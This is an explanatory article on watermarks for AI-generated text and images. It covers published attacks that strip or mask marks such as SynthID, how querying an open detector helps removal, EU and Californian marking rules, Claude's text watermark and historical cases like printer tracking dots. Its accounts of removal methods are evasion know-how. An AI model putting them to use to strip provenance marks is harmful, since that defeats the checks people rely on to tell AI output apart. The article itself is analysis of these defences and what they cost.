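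Picture watermarks can also be masked in much the same way. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) found that adding a second watermark made the first almost undetectable in four of the eight schemes they tested. For two others, the detectors still found 86% and 99% of the marks on one set of pictures, but misread more than a quarter of the payload bits. Like a masked page, the picture still carries a detectable mark, and because the second watermark usually remains readable, the picture may now appear to come from somebody else.

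The best choice of second watermark depended on the first, so the attacker had to know which scheme had made the first. Bulychev and colleagues trained a program to identify the scheme from the picture alone. It was correct for 95% of pictures like those it was trained on and 88% of others, although it wrongly detected a watermark in about a third of the unmarked pictures in the second group. Because it was trained on examples of each scheme, it could not have identified a scheme missing from those examples.

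None of those eight schemes was SynthID-Image, which may be harder to remove than most research watermarks. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that when Google combined several ordinary edits at their harshest settings, SynthID-O detected 98% of its marks and the best competing method detected 56%. A high removal rate against other schemes is therefore weak evidence about Google's.

Two university groups have tested SynthID itself. University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that the researchers' attack worked more than half the time across several systems, including SynthID, and used no information about where the pictures came from. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack that used neither the detector nor any knowledge of the scheme succeeded every time against SynthID-Image, though the sample was only 20 pictures.

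Twenty successes out of twenty are strong evidence that the attack often works. But an attack that works 86% of the time would still succeed in all twenty attempts about one time in twenty, and a small sample may not include the kinds of picture on which it fails. The Waterloo result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, since the attack removes the mark only a little more than half the time.

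In July 2026, Ars Technica nevertheless called SynthID "hard to break". *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French account of the article, says the mark proved particularly resistant to edits and compression. This agrees with Google's own tests of ordinary handling and does not contradict the university results, which came from attacks designed to remove the watermark. Research groups regularly remove SynthID, though a person with ordinary editing software may find it very hard to do so.

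Gowal and colleagues rely on making such attacks require a lot of resources, but Cao and colleagues' faster version takes half a second per picture, which suggests that an attack may now need few resources once someone has built it. Cao and colleagues also explored a program that recognises pictures their method has altered. It could alert a platform to the tampering but would not recover the lost watermark.

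### What a secret scheme adds

Keeping a scheme secret can only stop attacks that depend on knowing it. Let *p* be the success rate of the best general attack and *q* that of the best attack designed for the scheme. An attacker who knows the scheme can use whichever works better, so secrecy lowers the attacker's success rate by

*max(p, q) − p*.

In the picture contest, the winning team's results put this difference at 0.6 percentage points. The contest can't measure the difference precisely, but a general attack already removes about 96% of the marks, so knowing the method could add at most about four points. Bulychev and colleagues cite the contest as evidence that knowing the method leads to stronger removal, but the winners' scores give that claim little support, and Bulychev and colleagues' own experiments are better evidence for it.

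Secrecy may protect text more, because general attacks on text often fail. In Jovanović and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing was much more effective against most schemes when it used rules learned from samples, and attackers needed to know the scheme to learn those rules. Changing the key would also have made the rules useless against new text, even if the scheme were public.

Even if the design of a picture's watermark is secret, an attacker may be able to guess roughly where to look for it. Urs Hengartner, one of the Waterloo researchers, argues that a mark that is invisible and survives ordinary edits has to be encoded in how brightness varies across the picture. The argument does not cover every design, since Cao and colleagues note that the Waterloo attack does not work on marks built into the random numbers from which a model starts a picture.

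Limiting access to the detector can slow down even an attacker who knows nothing about the scheme, because the attacker can't be sure whether an attempt worked. Google gave up some of that protection when it opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026, as Romero reported. People can now use the detector to check a suspicious picture or to confirm that they have removed its mark.

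## What do AI developers disclose, and who may check for the mark?

Printer makers marked pages under a private arrangement that few of their customers knew about. Since 2 August 2026, a public law has required AI companies that serve the European Union to mark their output. The output must also be detectable as AI-made, which makes it hard to keep a watermark secret, because a company that offers a detector reveals that the mark exists.

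### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies to providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text. As quoted in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, it requires them to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", using methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Without the feasibility condition, the robustness requirement would be impossible to meet, because no known text watermark survives a thorough rewrite.

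The duty applies to companies outside Europe if people in the EU use their systems' output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the product built on it, as Anthropic does with the Claude app.

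Some output is exempt, including source code, short sequences of characters and the results of standard editing. The law firm Reed Smith says the final version of the Commission's guidelines also exempts translations.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to give providers of systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to comply. That grace period has ended. Content from before August does not need a mark.

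According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duty began. It planned to adopt them formally once it had translations into every EU language, and they would apply only from that adoption.

In the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) describes the aim as helping people to "distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content", and says that everyone likely to see the content should benefit. A hidden mark cannot do this for a reader who has no detector. Companies also have a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Under the guidelines, hidden marks alone do not meet this duty, and a company needs a notice that people can see or hear.

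### What the Code of Practice adds

A company can show that it complies by signing the voluntary Code. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and 95 are listed for the part on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way and may face more questions from the authorities.

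Under the Code of Practice, signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, even though the mark may be less reliable in shorter texts. They don't have to publish their watermarking scheme. A detector can be a public specification that anyone may implement, a downloadable program or an online service. With an online service, the company can keep the scheme and the key on its own computers. Signatories must measure their detectors' error rates, but they may use internal benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Authorities can ask for the documentation, but none of these measures requires a company to publish the error rates.

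Detectors must generally be free, and the general public must be able to use them if it may see the content. The exception is text, where companies may restrict access to a detector to the extent that its results could be "misleading or low-confidence". They must still give access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and schools. Any restriction may last only until better methods become available.

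The Code of Practice also recognises that a detector can help an attacker. Where uncontrolled access could weaken the watermark, companies must protect the detector according to good cybersecurity practice, and the drafters encourage them to limit the number of queries. A company that replaces its detector must ensure the new one recognises old marks. If it shuts down its own detector without replacing it, it must hand the detector to the authorities, even if it is going out of business. Companies must delete whatever people submit for checking as soon as the check is over, and may keep only minimal traffic records.

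One problem remains unsolved. A person with a suspicious text doesn't know which company's detector to try, and trying them all increases the risk of a false alarm. If each of the 95 signatories had its own detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false positive on an unmarked text would be

*1 − 0.999⁹⁵ ≈ 9%*.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They could use a shared detector or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. Anyone who can read a signpost may also be able to copy or delete it, so it would help honest checkers find the right detector but would be poor evidence by itself.

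### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as the European duty. It requires providers of systems with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in the output and give the public a free tool to read it, though they may limit access to the tool if there is a demonstrable security risk. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Anthropic cites only the EU in explaining Claude's text watermark, although the law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes the watermark as a response to both.

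China's rules are older and have applied since 1 September 2025. They rely mainly on visible labels and on hidden labels in a file's metadata, and they encourage watermarks but don't require them. Providers must explain their labelling in the user agreement. The rules also forbid anyone to supply tools for maliciously removing or forging labels. The European Code has a similar ban on marketing removal tools, but it binds only the companies that sign.

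| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Covers text? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden information | A machine-readable mark; details of the company and system are optional | Provider, system and version, time, and a unique identifier | Provider's name or code, and a reference number for the content |
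| Who can check | The public, except that companies may limit text detectors to vetted experts | The public | Platforms, which must check file metadata |

### How Claude's watermark became public

Most people learned of Claude's text watermark from press reports about a support page. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) reported on 11 August that Anthropic had not yet published any detection tools and that the marks could appear on human writing that Claude had edited. A day later, *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) warned communications teams that a press release they wrote themselves might carry an AI signature if Claude had tidied, translated or formatted it.

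Anthropic replied on 14 August with a longer explanation that named the scheme. It said that a light proofread may leave too little of the mark to detect. It also admitted that the mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

The explanation did not resolve the objection about translations, which Claude watermarks throughout. If Reed Smith's reading of the guidelines is right, Anthropic is marking text that the law exempts. The same applies to users outside Europe, because Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide. It wrote that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Anthropic may mark translations for a similar reason, since the watermark works at the level of the model, which produces translations and essays in the same way.

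By then the watermark was effectively no longer covert, although Android Authority still used the word "secretly" in its headline, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026). TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* ran for a time under a headline quoting a prediction that Claude would "start hemorrhaging customers". Stanciuc's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (2026), based on reporting by Business Insider, reports that some subscribers cancelled but gives no number.

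### Removal tools that nobody could test

The same article, from 19 August, reports that developers quickly offered tools to remove watermarks. American searches for "AI watermark remover" had risen 60% in a week. Guillaume Meyer, an entrepreneur in Paris, had built the first version of the most popular tool, Watermarks Remover, in about five hours. More than 14,000 users of the programming site GitHub had given it a star, which is roughly a "like".

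Meyer told Business Insider that he supported content attribution but thought watermarking "treats authorship as a binary thing". Anthropic's admission about heavy editing supports his criticism. The Code of Practice allows a detector to be more informative by reporting how much of a text the AI produced, or which parts. A statistical text watermark could give only a rough estimate of either, because each short passage contains little evidence.

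The tool's 14,000 stars measure interest in it, not whether it worked. It deletes hidden characters and metadata, then rewrites the text. Only the rewriting could affect Claude's text watermark, because the hidden characters and metadata don't carry it. Stanciuc notes that the tool does not guarantee that a watermark is gone. Its makers had little basis for promising more, because Anthropic had not released a detector.

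The first watermark removers may have had no marked text to work on. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic began marking Claude's output on 2 August, but that was the date from which newly launched models had to support the watermark. On 14 August Anthropic was still using the future tense: "Future Claude models will generate text that contains a watermark."

A developer could have obtained indirect evidence by running Google's public SynthID-Text code on an open model with their own key, rewriting the output and checking it with their own detector. That would show how well the rewriting works against a similar scheme, though not against Claude's exact settings. Published results for rewriting vary so much between schemes that an untested claim of success deserves little weight. Untested tools may still work, however. A complete rewrite by an unmarked model may well remove the watermark, and Anthropic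 wrote that replacing every word would.

### Does the promised detector exist?

In August Anthropic wrote that it would "soon" offer a detection API, a service that other programs can query. By early December 2026 the service was available only in what Anthropic calls a private preview. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that need to check marks in their own Claude output. Everyone else can register interest through a form, and Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

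All 19 Claude models listed on the same support page now support the text watermark in Anthropic's own products, though support is not always reliable in six older models. But in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, published on 20 November, Stellman (2026) pointed out that most people still could not test for the mark.

Anthropic has a free public checker for the signed labels that Claude attaches to files. Making the checker public carries little risk, because the key that checks a label cannot create one, and people already know that a screenshot removes the label.

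The private preview appears to fit the Code, whose list of experts is almost the same as Anthropic's, but it can still give one side of a dispute access that the other lacks. Suppose a university checks a student's essay and reports a match. The university qualifies for access as an educational organisation, but the student doesn't, and so can't check whether the detector makes mistakes by testing earlier drafts or other essays written without Claude. Companies may restrict text detectors because the results could mislead the public. The results could also mislead a disciplinary committee, though vetting at least gives the provider a chance to explain the detector's limits.

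Anthropic warns on the support page that a detected mark "is not fully conclusive". Neither of its public explanations gives a false positive rate or the length of text needed for a reliable result, so nobody outside the preview can judge how reliable a match is.

### Open or closed?

For pictures, by contrast, Google's SynthID detector has been open to users worldwide since October, and it covers a growing share of AI images. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its pictures in May 2026, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. A shared scheme saves people from trying one detector after another, but an attacker who learns to defeat SynthID may be able to use the same method on several companies' pictures.

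An open detector makes errors easier to find. Fact-checkers could report the apparent mistakes in Google's tool because they could run it themselves. If a closed text detector made the same mistake, the text's writer might never learn of it, or might learn of it only when accused of using AI.

Checking an error rate properly takes many queries. If a detector has a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* unmarked texts is

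*(1 − 0.001)ⁿ*,

which falls to about 5% when *n* is 3,000. An auditor therefore needs roughly 3,000 unmarked texts, and no errors on any of them, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. To confirm a rate of one in a million, the auditor would need about three million.

Someone trying to remove a mark needs far fewer. Suppose each rewrite has a chance *p* of removing it. A person without a detector has to pick one version and hope. A person with a detector can keep going until a version passes, and succeeds within *n* attempts with probability

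*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

If *p* is one quarter, ten attempts raise the chance of success from 25% to 94%. This overstates the advantage because it treats every attempt as independent, and a text that resists one rewrite will often resist the next. In the experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, watching the detector's score raised the removal rate by only ten percentage points. An open detector may therefore help attackers remove text watermarks less than the simple formula implies, but it would still help them, and it would also let forgers discard their failed attempts.

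Keeping the detector closed denies them that feedback, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the owner's claims, so an exaggerated claim of robustness could go unchallenged. Anthropic wrote that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely". This is plausible because it agrees with published experiments on other schemes, but readers without access to the detector have to take it on trust, just as users of Watermarks Remover have to trust that the program does something.

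### Ways to open a detector partly

The simplest compromise is to limit how many queries each person can make. But at 50 queries a day, an auditor would need two months to test 3,000 texts, while someone removing the mark from a single essay might finish in a morning. A strict limit therefore hinders honest testing more than it hinders removal, unless auditors get a separate allowance. The Code of Practice provides one by requiring that the experts on its list have free access with no limit on volume.

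Vetting users, as Anthropic does, addresses the problem more directly. Independent researchers with access could measure the false positive rate on thousands of texts and publish it, so the public would benefit from the test without having the tool. This works only if the company's terms let them publish and access stays with the people who applied for it. Many professions in many countries are eligible, so at least one account is likely to leak eventually.

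A company can also restrict what the detector reveals. Someone trying to remove the watermark can use a numerical score to tell whether each change has helped, but learns much less from a plain yes or no. The Code encourages companies to consider reserving detailed results for some users, though the stated reason is to avoid confusing the public. But a wrongly accused writer would also want the score, because a text that barely crossed the threshold is much weaker evidence than one that crossed it by a wide margin.

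Public-key detection would go furthest towards openness. It would give watermarks a separate checking key, as C2PA labels already have, so anyone could download the detector. Auditors could run it on millions of texts, and a student could check an essay without sending it to anyone. But public-key detection would do nothing against removal, because attackers could also run the detector as often as they liked, and no company could see or limit their queries. It is better suited to a watermark meant mainly to support an accusation than to one that must survive attempts to remove it.

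### A proof that allows for detector access

A better watermark might stay secure even when attackers can query its detector. In October 2026, Lee and Chang proved a result of this kind for images in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*. They argue that public detectors are becoming normal, partly because of the AI Act, and cite Google's public detector and the one Anthropic has promised.

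In the undetectable picture watermark of Gunn and colleagues, a secret code chooses the signs of the random numbers from which a model makes a picture. An undetectable mark can still be removable, because someone who already knows that a picture carries it can estimate the picture's starting numbers and work out which small changes will weaken the mark most. One defence hid this information by scrambling the numbers with a secret transformation, and its designers proved that it worked against attackers who had marked pictures but no detector.

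Lee and Chang showed that this defence fails once the attacker can submit a batch of queries to the detector. The secret transformation was the same for every picture, so an attacker could recover it from the answers to many queries and then use it on every later picture. The defence therefore had the same weakness as a static mark, although its marks changed.

Their own scheme scrambles each picture differently, based on a new random number. The software uses a long-term secret to hide that number in the picture, and the detector uses the same secret to recover it and undo the scrambling. Learning how one picture was scrambled therefore doesn't help an attacker with the next.

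The theorem compares a clever attacker with a clumsy one who adds random noise. Let σ be the largest change that the clever attacker may make to the starting numbers. Then

*Pr[attacker removes the mark, with change σ] ≤ Pr[random noise removes it, with change √2 σ] + negl(λ)*,

where negl(λ) is again a quantity that becomes negligible as the key gets longer. All the attacker's cunning is worth no more than permission to add about 41% more noise. Lee and Chang also proved that the factor √2 cannot be any smaller for their scheme.

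The guarantee is relative to noise of that size. If such noise often removes the mark, a clever attacker may often remove it too. The guarantee also covers only attackers with realistic computing power who keep their changes within the limit, and it relies on standard cryptographic assumptions. The theorem does not cover an attacker who redraws the picture so thoroughly that its starting numbers change beyond the limit, so it does not contradict the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues. Lee and Chang tested their scheme against some attacks that regenerate the picture and report that it withstood them, but this is experimental evidence, not part of the proof.

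The most important assumption is that the attacker submits all the queries as one batch, without using one answer to choose the next query, and receives the picture to be cleaned only afterwards. Lee and Chang argue that the batch is realistic because an attacker can spread a fixed set of queries over many accounts to avoid per-account limits, whereas choosing each query from the last answer takes time. But the proof does not cover a person who alters a picture, checks it in Google's detector and alters it again, which takes very little time for a single picture.

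The scheme also works only with models that build a picture from random numbers, so it does not help a company decide whether to open its text detector.

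## Where does the comparison with printers hold, and where does it fail?

Few people have written about tracking dots and AI watermarks together. One who has is brand, whose short online article *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026) defines a "spymark" as a hidden signal that makes people's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. It calls printer dots an early example and puts Google's SynthID in the same category. The article mainly argues that SynthID-O can carry enough data to identify a user. Its 136 bits have room for a 64-bit database number and 72 bits of error correction, and the number could lead to a record with the user's name and address.

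Thirty-seven bits would be enough to number each of the more than 100 billion images and videos people have made with Google's tools, but having room for a number does not show that Google embeds one. Google has also announced its watermark, SynthID, so users can know about it, whereas most printer owners could not have known about tracking dots before 2004. The comparison works better for consent. GeekWire complained of Claude's watermark in August 2026 that "you can't turn it off", and owners of colour laser printers can't turn off the dots either.

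EFF, which decoded the DocuColor dots, has also published an essay on AI watermarks, but the essay does not mention printers. Nobody seems to have compared the two systems point by point, so the verdicts in the last column below are inferences from separate evidence about each system.

| | Tracking dots | AI watermarks | Effect on the AI watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | None known in the DocuColor code | A secret number, or the weights of a network | Stronger against reading and forgery |
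| Pattern | Fixed, apart from the date and time on some machines | Changes with the words or the picture | Stronger against learning from samples |
| Payload | One machine, often with the minute of printing | Often only the provider | Weaker for tracing, but easier to preserve |
| Repair after exposure | Firmware stays in printers already sold | The provider can replace a key on its servers | Stronger for new output |
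| Cost of samples | Pages from many people's printers | Thousands of answers for a few dollars | Weaker |
| Remaking the content | Possible, but the marked sheet remains | Another model can do it quickly | Weaker |
| Unmarked alternatives | Black-and-white printers, inkjets, some colour lasers | Models that anyone can download | Weaker |

### Keys and patterns

The AI watermark's biggest advantage over printer dots is its secret key. Anthropic explains its text watermark with a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves look random, but an observer who knows pi can recognise the game afterwards. Anyone can look up pi, so taken literally, the example describes a mark without a key, like the DocuColor grid. Claude's software uses a sequence that only someone with Anthropic's key can calculate, so publishing the method does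 not let everyone read and copy the mark, whereas it did with the dots.

This protection ends if the key leaks, and it does nothing against removal.

A changing pattern also makes an AI watermark harder to decode, although in printers change had the opposite effect. The DocuColor's changing dots revealed how it recorded the time, while people who tried to read Canon's fixed code failed. Each change in a code without a key gives a clue to its layout. A key makes the changes look random, so an outsider needs far more samples.

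### Who the mark identifies

Claude's watermark doesn't record which machine was used or at what minute, so it is much less useful than a DocuColor grid for tracing a leak or a forged ticket. It is also easier to preserve, because edits that leave a mark detectable can still garble a serial number, as Google's tests of SynthID-O showed.

Companies can choose a longer payload, however, and Microsoft has done so. *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) examines the image generator in Windows Paint. Even on PCs that generate the picture themselves, Paint first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns the approved prompt with a GUID, a 128-bit number intended to be unique, and Paint hides that number in the pixels. If Paint cannot add the mark, it reports an error and withholds the picture. Users can turn off the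 visible Copilot logo, but that setting does not control the hidden number.

Microsoft could therefore link a picture to a request if it kept a record of the numbers it issued, much as a manufacturer could link a serial number to a sale. As an error check, Paint adds up the GUID's 16 bytes and stores the last eight bits of the total. Like the DocuColor's parity dots, this catches misreadings but would not stop a forger who knew the layout.

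Marks that identify more than the provider may become common. The unique identifier that California requires identifies the content, not the user, but a provider that logs requests could use it to link the content to the user who requested it.

### Replacing a broken mark

An AI text watermark is much easier to repair than a printer code when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can change the watermark key overnight. Xerox could not withdraw the DocuColor code from the printers it had sold, and at least one of those printers was still producing it in 2024.

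Old text keeps its old mark, though, and the detector has to keep checking for it. Suppose a company changes its key every month for ten years, and the check for each of the 120 keys has a false positive rate of one in a thousand. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one key is

*1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 11%*.

To bring the total error rate back to one in a thousand, the company would have to limit the rate for each check to about one in 120,000. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the detector would then need roughly one and a half to two times as much text to catch the same share of marks. Frequent key changes protect new text but make short texts harder to test.

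Image watermarks that depend on a network's weights are harder to repair, and Paint is even more like a printer because its marking software is on the user's own computer. Li became suspicious because the file that adds the Copilot logo was 1.67 megabytes, far larger than it needed to be, and could then take the program apart. Xerox doesn't seem to have updated its old machines. Microsoft can update Paint, but it can't make people delete old copies.

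### The price of samples

EFF depended on strangers to print its samples of printer dots and mail them in. Samples of an AI text watermark are easier to collect, which makes the watermark weaker. Each can cost a fraction of a cent, and one person can collect them all if the provider marks everyone's answers with the same key.

The difference is smaller than it looks from the prices. Once EFF had published the layout, anyone could read a printer's code from a single DocuColor page, whereas learning a keyed watermark takes thousands of answers from the model and gives only an approximation. AI providers can also see the requests and may block an account that asks the same odd question thousands of times, while Xerox could not tell when somebody was printing test sheets.

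### Remaking the content

Embedding a watermark in content during generation allows a strong signal without harming quality, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). In text, however, the watermark then depends on the words. A printer can fill a page that reads only "2 + 2 = 4" with copies of its code, but the text itself has no room for a watermark. Rewording the text also removes the watermark, and EFF points out that a less sophisticated model can do the rewording.

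An AI watermark is clearly easier to remove than tracking dots. Retyping a printed page gives a copy without the dots, but the original sheet still has them, which matters when the sheet itself is valuable, as the Pokémon cards were. A paragraph from a chatbot has no original in that sense, and a reworded version is usually just as useful. More people may also want to remove an AI watermark, because a student may gain a good deal by hiding the use of a chatbot, while most people who print in colour gain nothing by hiding which printer they used.

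### Avoiding the mark altogether

The tracing system was designed for counterfeiting, and counterfeiters had few unmarked machines to choose from. They needed colour, and in 1995 the members of one Japanese trade association made all the world's colour copiers. People who wanted to print an anonymous leaflet had more choice. They could use a black-and-white printer, which has no yellow toner to print the dots. An inkjet may also have been an option, since the codes that outsiders have published all come from colour laser printers and copiers.

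No AI industry association has that kind of coverage. GeekWire reported in August that only 82 of the European Code's roughly 190 signatories had signed its section on marking, and the number has since risen to 95. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* describes open-source models that do not watermark their output as a threat to the whole approach. It also mentions research on building a watermark into an open text model's weights so that the mark survives some editing of the output. Such a mark would cover only the models whose developers chose to add it.

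Open models weaken AI watermarks more than inkjet printers weakened tracking dots. People can avoid the dots by printing a new page on an inkjet, but they can't use an inkjet to remove the dots from a page that came out of a laser printer. With a downloaded model, they can write an essay that has no watermark and also rewrite a watermarked essay to remove the mark.

### Three other hidden marks

Printers are only one precedent, and some of what happened to the dots resulted from circumstances that AI companies do not share, such as having firmware in machines already sold. Outsiders also investigated three other hidden marks between 2000 and 2006. All three are well known because the outsiders succeeded, so they are not evidence of how often hidden marks fail.

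| Mark | What was secret | How long it lasted | What broke | What remained useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDMI music watermarks | The schemes and keys | The marks fell within three weeks, and a patent already described one scheme | Resistance to removal | Audio watermarks that players check automatically |
| BOWS picture watermark | The scheme | Less than four months | Resistance to removal | A method for finding weaknesses in a detector |
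| EURion circles on banknotes | The pattern that copiers look for | About six years | Secrecy and resistance to forgery | Blocking copies of banknotes |

### Music watermarks and a legal threat

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, wanted music players to use watermarks to recognise and reject compressed songs. On 15 September 2000 it challenged the public to defeat four watermarks and two other protections by 8 October. A team from Princeton and Rice universities defeated all four watermarks, as Craver, McGregor and colleagues describe in *Reading Between the Lines*.

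For each watermark, SDMI supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. Contestants had to remove the mark from the second song without spoiling the sound. An online "oracle" tested their attempts, but SDMI revealed nothing about how the marks worked.

The team needed little of that information. In one case it measured how the mark had changed the first song and reversed the same change in the second. It defeated another mark by stretching and squeezing the music's timing by at most 0.6 milliseconds, a method it had devised for a different scheme. For one of the four watermarks, the altered music passed SDMI's own listening tests. Whether the other attacks audibly damaged the music remained in dispute.

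The researchers also looked more closely at one scheme, which hid pairs of faint echoes in the music and changed their delays about fifty times a second. Knowing this was enough to search for patents, and they found one that seemed to cover the method. The patent's owner was by then part of a company called Verance. The sequence of delays, which appeared to be the key, repeated every 16 steps, or about three times a second. If it repeated throughout, a two-minute clip contained about 375 repetitions.

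The designers probably repeated the mark because a detector can then find it in any excerpt of a song, just as an examiner can find a printer's code on a scrap of paper. SynthID-Text achieves something similar by basing each choice on only the four preceding tokens. In every case, a mark that works on fragments also gives outsiders recurring material to study.

The SDMI contest was easier in some ways than attacking an AI watermark. Google tries not to release the same picture with and without its mark. Stellman points out that most people have no oracle for Claude's text, though for pictures, Google's public detector now provides something close to SDMI's oracle. But Craver and colleagues thought a real pirate would have had more information than SDMI gave them, and a pirate would have had no deadline.

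The team had given up any claim to the prize money, which came with a confidentiality agreement, so that it could publish. Oppenheim (2001) then sent a legal threat, *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, written for SDMI on the letterhead of the American recording industry's association. He urged the researchers to withdraw their paper from a workshop later that month and have it destroyed, and warned that they might otherwise face action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that restricts the circumvention of copy protection. Verance's watermark was already in commercial use, he wrote, and any information that helped people remove it "would seriously jeopardize the technology". If he was right, the watermark depended on keeping its scheme secret, which Kerckhoffs had advised against.

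The researchers withdrew the paper, and Oppenheim then said that SDMI had never intended to sue. The researchers went to court with EFF's support. IT World Canada reported that they first presented their findings publicly at a security conference in Washington that August. The threat had delayed publication by less than four months. They later dropped the case, citing assurances from the government and the industry, according to EFF's *Felten v RIAA*.

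After the episode, Verance released another audio watermark, Cinavia, in 2010, and support for it became mandatory in consumer Blu-ray players. People who know how to remove a watermark can evade such a system, but for everyone else, the player checks for the mark whenever they play a disc.

### A contest over three pictures

From December 2005 to March 2006, the first Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS) challenged researchers to remove a watermark of unknown design from three pictures. The results had to reach a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 30 decibels, and the team with the highest average won. For pictures with 256 levels of brightness, this measure is

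*PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)*,

where MSE is the mean squared change to a pixel. The limit of 30 decibels allows a typical change of about eight levels.

Scott Craver, from the SDMI team, was also among the winners here. Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007), in *How we broke the BOWS watermark*, write that before attacking the scheme in earnest, they identified the mathematical transform it used and the band of frequencies that held the mark. They also found that the detector was unusually sensitive to spikes of noise.

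They did this by provoking severe false alarms, exploiting a flaw they named "superrobustness", in which a mark survives too much damage. Suppose an attacker erases everything from a picture except one narrow band of detail, and the detector still finds the mark. The picture is ruined, but the attacker has learned where the mark is. Anyone who can use a detector freely can run experiments like this one.

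Another team, Bennour, Dugelay and Matta (2007, *Watermarking attack*), removed the mark from all three pictures by exploiting similarities between parts of a picture, though two of the pictures needed extra steps to keep the quality above the limit. Removal therefore didn't require knowing the scheme. That knowledge probably helped the BOWS winners do less damage, although the winners of the 2024 NeurIPS contest did slightly less damage without it.

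### The circles on banknotes

Many colour copiers will not copy money. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a single slide, explains how they recognise it. They detect five circles, each a millimetre across, in a fixed arrangement that appears on many banknotes. The circles are usually yellow and, like tracking dots, stand out in the blue part of a scan. They first appeared on banknotes in about 1996.

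The EURion pattern has no key, and anyone can draw it. *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*, an online post from June 2004, reports that one copier reacted to five circles on an otherwise blank sheet as if the sheet were money. A mark this easy to forge would be useless as evidence, but central banks still use EURion, and it appears on the notes that Japan introduced in 2024.

The EURion pattern lasted because forging it does little harm. Someone who adds the circles to a concert ticket makes it harder to copy but incriminates nobody. The pattern also works when nobody suspects a forgery, because the copier checks every page. Tracking dots and AI watermarks help only when somebody checks for them. If a social network checked every uploaded picture, AI watermarks would work more like EURion, but false positives and forged watermarks would affect far more people.

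Besides the circles, the central banks had a separate detector, which the watermarking company Digimarc developed for their anti-counterfeiting group, the successor to SSG-2. By 2004 it was part of image editors such as Adobe Photoshop. Adobe said it had received neither the source code nor the details of the algorithm.

*Software Detection of Currency (2004)* describes tests of this detector from the outside. The software accepted part of a £10 note that contained all its known EURion patterns. It rejected a version one pixel column wider, even with the circles blanked out, so it was evidently detecting something else. It recognised a section of a £20 note until the tester rotated the image by about 11 degrees. The page also suggests that users could probably bypass the detector by altering the program that called it, since both ran on their own computers.

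The tester could not get the detector to produce a false positive. Adobe had rejected earlier versions because they produced too many, and it could insist on a better one because adding the detector was optional. The central banks wanted to stop counterfeiters, but Adobe would have had to answer to its customers if false positives kept them from opening ordinary pictures.
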